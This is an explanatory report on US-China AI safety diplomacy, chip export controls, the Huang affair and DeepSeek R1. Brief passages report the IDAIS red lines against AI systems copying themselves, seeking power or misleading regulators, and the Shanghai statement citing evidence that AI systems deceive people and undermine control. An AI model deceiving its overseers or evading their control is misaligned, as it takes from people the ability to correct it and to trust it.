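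The organisers had wanted more Chinese signatories. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit, and thinks that those that stayed away may still have been interested. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined shortly before the Paris summit, along with Nvidia and Magic from the US. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had still not signed, which left Zhipu as the only signatory among the four main Chinese developers.

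On the last day in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union also set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone acquire chemical weapons or evades human oversight. China was not among them, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. A startup was therefore the only Chinese party to make a commitment on thresholds at Seoul.

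### The Chinese companies' own commitments

Contact between the two industries shrank during 2024, and in July OpenAI cut off developers in China. Yet in December, Chinese companies adopted safety commitments from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) that partly resembled those made in Seoul. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud business, but not Moonshot.

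The two sets of commitments compare as follows.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Define thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, with reasons and examples | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| A model that crosses the limit | Continue only if safeguards bring the risk back below the threshold; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | Describe how the company identifies and reduces risks; no promise to stop |
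| Testing | Test before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; consider results from outside testers and governments | Have experts try to make the model fail before each release or update; check its reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data and users' data, look for weak points in infrastructure, prepare for security incidents |
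| Open-weight models | No separate clause | Take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources, and review them continuously | Name a leader for safety and set up a specialist team |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework; give home governments details too sensitive for the public | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks |
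| Research | Give priority to research on risks to society | Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots |

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones, and Singer found some identical wording. The description is fair for testing, staffing and openness, but wrong for the most demanding Seoul commitment, which is to withhold a model whose risks exceed a threshold the company has set. A Chinese signatory could find that its model helped people make weapons, disclose the risk, release the model anyway and arguably still keep its word. A company that had set a Seoul threshold for this danger would break its word by releasing a model that exceeded it, although it might have set the threshold so high that no model would reach it.

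The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul commitments on data, infrastructure and open-source releases. Its clause on open-source projects may be important because Chinese companies publish so many of their models, but it lets each company decide what is appropriate.

Singer suggests that thresholds may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to lift the economy. Beijing was also still trying to reassure technology companies after its crackdown on them. The government's view mattered because the commitments were less independent of the state than the label "self-regulation" implies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and the same ministry guides the alliance. The alliance's pledges in 2019 and 2020 prepared the ground for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and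 deepfakes. These ties make the promises more likely to become law. They also make a signature weaker evidence of what a company believes, because a firm that depends on the ministry's goodwill would find it awkward to refuse.

CAICT and several partners presented a revised version in Shanghai in July 2025. In the text on Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity site, companies also promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations and to exchange experience with foreign counterparts. The revision still contains no promise to halt development, and it drops the reference to uncontrollable elements in AI agents, which was the closest the original came to mentioning loss of control.

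### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Meanwhile, scientists from China and the West were proposing stricter limits than either group of companies had accepted. Four of them convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. Two of the conveners, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, had won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The others were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. The participants called for coordinated research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks.

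The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a more specific plan. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants named five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
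- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

They wanted governments to register the most powerful models and training runs. A country's companies would be able to sell abroad only if an international audit found that the country's rules met global standards. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and both developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At Seoul, by contrast, each company could choose its own limits.

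Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed the Beijing statement. The list of signatories in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes nobody from an American developer. The scientists also presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, describes the officials as enthusiastic. The organisers had an interest in reporting a warm reception, and China did not adopt the red lines in Geneva two months later or sign the ministers' statement on thresholds in Seoul.

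The participants' *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from their September meeting in Venice, asked each state to set up an authority to detect and respond to AI accidents. These authorities would report incidents to one another and draw up a global emergency plan. Developers of powerful models would have to submit a safety case, a detailed argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system was safe. The participants also wanted research into how states could check one another's claims, for instance through audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such methods, neither Washington nor Beijing could safely rely on the other's promise to restrain its companies.

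The Venice signatories included Tang Jie, chief scientist at the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at the US developer Anthropic. Bowman also signed a statement in Shanghai in July 2025, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. The Shanghai statement concerned evidence that some AI systems already deceived people and undermined attempts to control them. Its signatories asked governments to require safety tests before and after release, and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify. They included two CAICT staff who also held posts in the AI Industry Alliance, so people close to the Chinese company commitments were willing to endorse much stricter language in a personal capacity.

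A fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse. The participants warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some of states' cyberattack abilities, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Developers took only a limited part in the dialogues. No staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot signed any of the first four statements. Staff of other developers did sign, but they could not bind their employers. Zhipu stands out because senior people from the company signed statements in Beijing and Venice, and it joined both sets of company commitments.

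IDAIS was one of several unofficial channels. A separate group met by video for the second time in August 2024. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024) lists people from private companies in the Chinese delegation and names Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers as the American co-chairs. Summers, a former treasury secretary, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

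### Two UN resolutions and a network without China

In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus, one proposed by the US and the other by China. The American resolution, adopted in March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that respects human rights. The Chinese one, adopted at the start of July, asked countries to help poorer states build their own AI skills and infrastructure. Each government supported the other's resolution, which was easy because neither text was binding, dealt with military AI or restricted what developers could build.

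The US and its partners limited the technical work to a smaller group. In Seoul on 21 May, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The signatories included the US, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). Their statement established a network of AI safety institutes such as UK AISI, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Members met in San Francisco in November to discuss common standards, the law firm RPC reported.

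China had no official counterpart to these institutes in 2024, which gave the founders a practical reason to leave it out of the network, though the members were also mostly American allies. Leaving China out extended the division that began with the Bletchley testing plan, since American developers, but not Chinese ones, would help shape the network's tests. China later created its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

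### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, their last meeting before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer, writing two months later, could name no other US-Chinese agreement on frontier AI that had gained traction.

The statement required little of either side. The US had already made human control its policy in 2022, and China was not known to be planning anything different. Neither had to scrap a system, reveal how its forces worked or limit its warheads. That also explains how Beijing could agree in November after suspending arms control consultations in July. Human control applied equally to both countries, whereas a limit on warheads would have kept China at a disadvantage. China's arsenal had grown from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in January 2024,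 against 3,708 for the US, according to estimates that RSIS cites.

The companies were not involved in the two presidents' agreement on nuclear launch decisions either. A deal on testing frontier models would have needed the developers' help and might have slowed them down, and any deal on chips would have affected the main source of American leverage. Governments make nuclear launch decisions, so the presidents could agree on them without the companies' help and without harming anyone's business.

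The promise not to let machines decide on nuclear strikes did not depend much on trust, even though neither side could check whether the other was keeping it. A country that broke it would mostly endanger itself, because a mistake could bring retaliation. By contrast, each country could gain by breaking the two governments' 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets online for their companies' benefit. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable.

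Years of unofficial talks had also prepared the two sides better for this subject than for others. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, points to nuclear command and control as a separate topic that the two governments took up in 2024. The subject was narrow enough to cover in one sentence, but that sentence applies only to the final decision. Both armed forces can still use AI to detect missiles or advise commanders, so the danger of a false alarm remains.

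### The Security Council in December 2024

The US held the Security Council's presidency in December and convened a meeting on AI on the 19th, chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. As in July 2023, the Council heard from someone at an American developer but nobody at a Chinese one. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave nearly the opposite message to the one Jack Clark had given in 2023.

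LeCun told the Council that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even that it was much more dangerous than search engines and textbooks, according to the United Nations transcript. He expected systems to surpass human intelligence, probably within one or two decades, but thought they would "do our bidding and remain under our control". He wanted governments to help build a free, open model trained in data centres around the world, and to ensure that their regulations did not hinder open models. Meta released its own Llama models as free, open models, and LeCun said people had downloaded them 650 million times. His advice suited Meta's strategy, as Clark's call for testing had suited Anthropic's. More usefully for diplomats, his remarks showed that American developers disagreed about how dangerous their products were.

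The other expert, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, worried that a few large companies and countries controlled most AI research. She proposed an international research institute and much more public investment.

Blinken wanted the Council to help set international norms on AI and "eventually enforce" them. He condemned repressive governments that used AI to watch journalists and dissidents, but did not name China. He also listed Washington's actions, including the voluntary commitments it had secured from American companies and the new network of safety institutes.

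China's representative welcomed the Lima statement, then objected to "small circles" of countries that imposed their rules on others. He told the Council that AI was not a cake for a small group to share and that the UN should be the main place for governing it. Russia did not want the Security Council to take up AI as a separate subject. Its representative argued that a global question needed a forum open to every state, and complained that the US had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies eight days earlier.

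## Chip export controls and the developers' lobbying over them, 2022 to 2026

Chinese officials complained about US restrictions on advanced AI chips at the Security Council in 2023 and again in the Geneva talks of 2024. The United States introduced the restrictions in October 2022 and has revised them several times since, sometimes to close a loophole that a chipmaker had found and sometimes as part of a trade deal.

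An AI developer needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. BIS considers some applications case by case and applies a "presumption of denial" to others, which means they will almost certainly fail.

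### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores chips on two measures, defined in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The first is total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually handle about twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time, so multiplying by the bit length gives a similar score for both.

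The official formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles this figure because the industry counts each such step as two operations. Chipmakers' datasheets normally include the doubling, so a reader can multiply the datasheet figure by the bit length. BIS uses the highest score a chip reaches at any bit length and ignores the faster speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

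The second measure, performance density, is the first score divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could link many small, efficient chips that each fell below the limit on total performance.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it fits any row of this table.

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
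| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a performance score and a density that are both more than three times the upper limits. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists it at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,832 (1,979 × 8) against a limit of 4,800. The 16-bit figures give almost the same score (989 × 16 = 15,824). The chip's density is 19.4, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024).

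Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the export-control thresholds. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Multiplying that figure by the bit length of 8 gives a performance score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density of 2.9 is also below the 3.2 threshold, so it meets none of the four sets of criteria for control. The H20 is a cut-down H100. Dividing performance by density gives an area of about 816 square millimetres for both chips, so Nvidia evidently kept the large piece of silicon and reduced its performance, which lowered both scores.

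Neither score accounts for memory speed. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and this often takes longer than the calculation. The H20 can read 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100 3.35. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) found that the H20, with its faster memory, runs language models more than 20% faster than the H100, though it is much slower at training them.

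### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military reasons for the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's policy of using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons.

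The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by cutting this speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The H800, which DeepSeek used, kept most of the H100's value for training. In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange speed criterion with the density measure, which covered both chips. Nvidia announced the H20 the following month.

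Companies complained that the first rule was too complicated and that BIS had issued it without consulting them properly. They also asked for more time before such rules took effect. BIS simplified parts of the rule but replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Those buyers could still stockpile the A800 and H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell in China until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023.

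BIS also restricted the machines that make chips and, in 2024, the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. These controls may matter more in the long run than the limits on finished chips, because they slow Huawei and other Chinese firms trying to replace Nvidia.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. The United States and 18 close partners formed the top tier and could buy freely. Most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, though approved data centres could get more. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' trained parameters. Its main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from buying or using chips through third countries.

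The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It kept the older controls on China and warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But dropping the rule left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy restricted chips. About a year later, the Commerce Department said it would require licences for those sales. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

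### The H20, the H200 and the trade talks

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was under the published limits. Three months later it said it would grant the licences, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a similar chip from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may make the arrangement unlawful.

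Other controls became part of the trade talks. In July 2025 BIS lifted a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets. That November it suspended for a year a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). American governments had previously refused to negotiate over export controls in this way.

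When Washington approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for China. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken antitrust terms dating from 2020. The Congressional Research Service suspected that China was using these measures to press for better chips. Protecting Huawei's sales is another likely motive. In December 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that Chinese buyers would no longer accept weakened chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). A Republican senator who had just met him said that Nvidia was not selling chips in China at the time.

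On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 for a 25% fee to the US government. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same score of 15,832, about 6.7 times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The memory-speed limit addressed a gap in the earlier rules that the H20 had exposed.

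An exporter has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider a sale case by case:

- An independent American laboratory has tested a sample of the chips in the United States.
- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
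- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, calculated that China could still acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips under the 50% cap (CNAS, 2026). China still cannot acquire Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip performs roughly 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 40,000.

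### Overseas data centres and the rules in December 2026

Chinese companies could generally rent chips legally, because the export rules covered shipments of chips and not access to them. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was already a leading customer of American cloud companies. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the resulting policy as sending mixed signals, because in the same month the administration opened H200 sales and Congress considered closing off remote access.

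On 16 November 2026, BIS addressed remote access by requiring a supplier to get a licence before sending restricted chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million points of total processing performance. An H100 scores 15,832 points, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model underlying R1, according to its technical report, so the licence requirement would apply even to a rental well below that size.

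The rule also applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, and to intermediaries who rent on their behalf. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier must assume that the sale needs a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt, which could help social media and shopping companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave 19 November as the expected effective date, so the deadline should fall in mid-February 2027.

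The same rule formally cancelled the diffusion rule, although the two partly overlap. The main chip controls in December 2026 are as follows.

| Sale | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200s and slower restricted chips, sent from the US to customers in China | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| Faster chips, sent to China | Presumption of denial |
| Restricted chips, sent to Chinese companies' operations in other countries | Presumption of denial |
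| Restricted chips for any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million points of performance | Licence needed, with case-by-case review |
| Restricted chips, sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence needed, with case-by-case review; American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports |

The Commerce Department said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the data-centre rule, an odd thing for a department to say about its own regulation. The announcement came four days after Huang resigned from Nvidia over a scandal that also raised questions about the Commerce Department.

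### What the companies asked for

Anthropic has argued for tighter controls more openly than any other frontier developer. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek's success did not show the controls had failed. He expected developers to spend any savings from cheaper training on better models, so they would still want as many chips as they could get. In April 2025 Anthropic publicly supported the diffusion rule. It asked the government to lower the number of chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could import without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement.

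Nvidia is a chipmaker, not a frontier developer in the sense used here, but it has lobbied harder on export controls than the developers have. It called the diffusion rule "misguided" in January 2025. Huang says that he supports export controls and wants American companies to have the best chips first, but that restrictions have not slowed China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the wider chip industry, also opposed the diffusion rule. It argued in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the rule imposed worldwide licensing and national quotas on mainstream products and could weaken American leadership.

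OpenAI took a middle position. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, it supported keeping the three tiers of countries and excluding China, but wanted more countries admitted to the top tier so that American companies could sell to them. This change would suit OpenAI, which was planning data centres abroad. That August its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he doubted that export controls would work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways round them.

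DeepSeek had no say in Washington, but its founder gave the controls' supporters some of their best evidence. Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. CNAS reports that Chinese AI companies generally describe the chip shortage as their main bottleneck. A company that hopes for more chips has a reason to say this, but it was also awkward for a Chinese founder to admit that American restrictions were working.

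All these positions fit the companies' commercial interests, since the controls reduce Nvidia's sales and weaken Anthropic's and OpenAI's Chinese competitors. There is some evidence that Anthropic's position goes beyond self-interest. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, yet two months later Amodei publicly compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

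### The Huang affair

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. She faces no public charges. He says that he did not believe she was a spy and that he never gave her confidential information. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, following an intervention by Trump.

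The affair matters for chip policy mainly because of Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel had made that decision after the company ran into obstacles inspecting some shipments, and that he himself learned of it only later.

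Huang also told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, saying that chips sold to Megaspeed were reportedly turning up in Shanghai.

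Huang's concession undercut a position Nvidia had taken for years. In 2025, Anthropic cited cases of smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". Huang told the senators he had first suspected diversion around 2025. After hearing the general counsel in private, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee compared Nvidia's controls to those of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

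Senators also asked whether Nvidia had bought influence. Huang confirmed that the company had donated $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that the donation came a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales. Trump owns Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies a conflict of interest. The timing is suspicious but does not prove a bargain. Huang testified that Trump had asked for nothing in return for supporting his reinstatement.

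Warren accused Nvidia of successfully lobbying in 2025 to remove chip restrictions from the annual defence bill. That will be harder to repeat now that two bills to tighten chip exports, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support from both parties. Huang has promised a new compliance chief, a board committee on export controls and software to track chips, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. The congressional committee expects Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not.

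### Whether the controls buy time for safety

Amodei made the safety argument for controls most directly in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that if democratic countries denied China chips and chipmaking machines for a few years, they would gain a lead they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Without that lead, a company that slowed down to test its models would risk being overtaken.

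For this to work, the controls first have to leave China short of computing power, and they probably have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving and selling so quickly.

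*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut this to 1.2 to 6.7 times. The range is wide because nobody knew how much China would buy or how much American developers would use the fastest modes of the new Blackwell chips. The estimate also predates the 50% cap on sales, so the actual rule should reduce the American lead less than the worst case. Both groups oppose selling H200s to China, but Chinese manufacturing is so far behind that moderately different assumptions would not close the gap.

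Smuggling and renting reduce the shortage by an unknown amount. A 2025 CNAS study by Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors have brought cases involving much smaller quantities. In one, authorities stopped shipments of ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. Applied Materials, an American manufacturer of chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for sending about $126 million of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea.

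The next requirement is that a shortage of chips produces a lead in models, but this effect is much weaker. Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to 2025, a small gap given the twentyfold difference in computing power. One reason is that training a single model takes only a fraction of a country's chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips when Elon Musk's xAI was building a cluster of 200,000. The shortage probably has a clearer effect on how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve. Z.ai's delayed releases in 2026 suggest that it can affect new models too.

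The argument's last claim, that American developers will use their lead to work on safety, is its weakest. The export rules impose duties on the companies that ship and host chips, but none on the developers that benefit. Competition can also discourage safety regulation. David Sacks treated the arrival of Kimi K3 as a reason to avoid heavy regulation, and Washington has set no target for its lead. The controls have therefore provided some time, perhaps a few months, but there is no arrangement for using it.

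### Whether the controls damage the talks

Chinese officials and scholars argue that the US cannot ask for cooperation on safety while trying to hold back Chinese technology. A government that suspects the US of trying to hold it back will see a proposed limit on training as another way to do so. It will also hesitate to reveal weaknesses in its models, since the US could use them to justify further restrictions.

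The dispute may also undermine some technical ways to verify an agreement. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 suggested that mechanisms built into AI chips could help states verify each other's promises. American lawmakers want to use similar mechanisms to find smuggled chips. Chinese officials have already treated Nvidia's chips as a possible security threat, so they are unlikely to trust an American chip that reports how its owner uses it.

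The best evidence for this view is the Geneva talks of May 2024, which ended after a single round in which China objected to the restrictions. Yet other meetings went ahead soon after Washington tightened the rules. BIS issued the October 2023 controls two weeks before Chinese officials went to Bletchley and a month before Xi agreed at Woodside to hold talks on AI. In Lima in November 2024, Xi accepted human control over nuclear weapons while the chip restrictions were still in place.

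Relaxing the controls has not reliably improved relations either. After Washington approved the H20 in 2025, Beijing objected to the chip and took action against Nvidia. The two countries agreed on an AI incident channel eight months after H200 sales opened in January 2026. A supporter of relaxation could credit the sales, but these were part of a broader easing of trade tensions that could explain both developments, and by September the administration had also closed the opening for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

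Chip controls seem to limit what the two governments can agree on more than whether they meet. China has joined statements that require little of it, but has not accepted limits on its developers while it is short of chips. Washington's habit of trading controls for magnets and tariff concessions also gives Beijing a reason to save any concession on AI for a larger bargain that includes chips. In 2026 the two governments kept chips out of their AI talks. The US issued its rule on overseas data centres two months after they agreed on the incident channel.

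## 2025: DeepSeek's rise and the closing of US services to Chinese firms

In January 2025, more than two years after the first chip controls, DeepSeek published a model about as good at mathematics and programming as the best one OpenAI was selling. The US government became less willing to discuss AI safety abroad that year, and American developers warned it about their Chinese competitors. In September, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world.

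### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, on 20 January. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1, but it kept the weights private and hid most of o1's reasoning from users. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the model. It also published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's output.

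R1 grew out of V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason mainly by trial and error, as the company explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model produced 16 answers to each question, and a program checked which ones were right. DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards for the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

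Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. The method needs questions whose answers a computer can check, but no human examples of good reasoning.

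An early version of R1 improved its accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 with thousands of example conversations and more training.

| Test | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
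| Codeforces, competition programming (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek tested R1 itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, saying that o1 was difficult to access from mainland China. The comparison is therefore approximate, but it supports the view that R1 had nearly caught up with o1 in reasoning and was weaker on factual knowledge.

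### What the cost figures leave out

The best-known claim about DeepSeek is that it trained a leading model for less than $6 million. The figure comes from the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which said that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A later revision of the R1 paper put the extra training for R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, bringing the total for both models to about $5.9 million.

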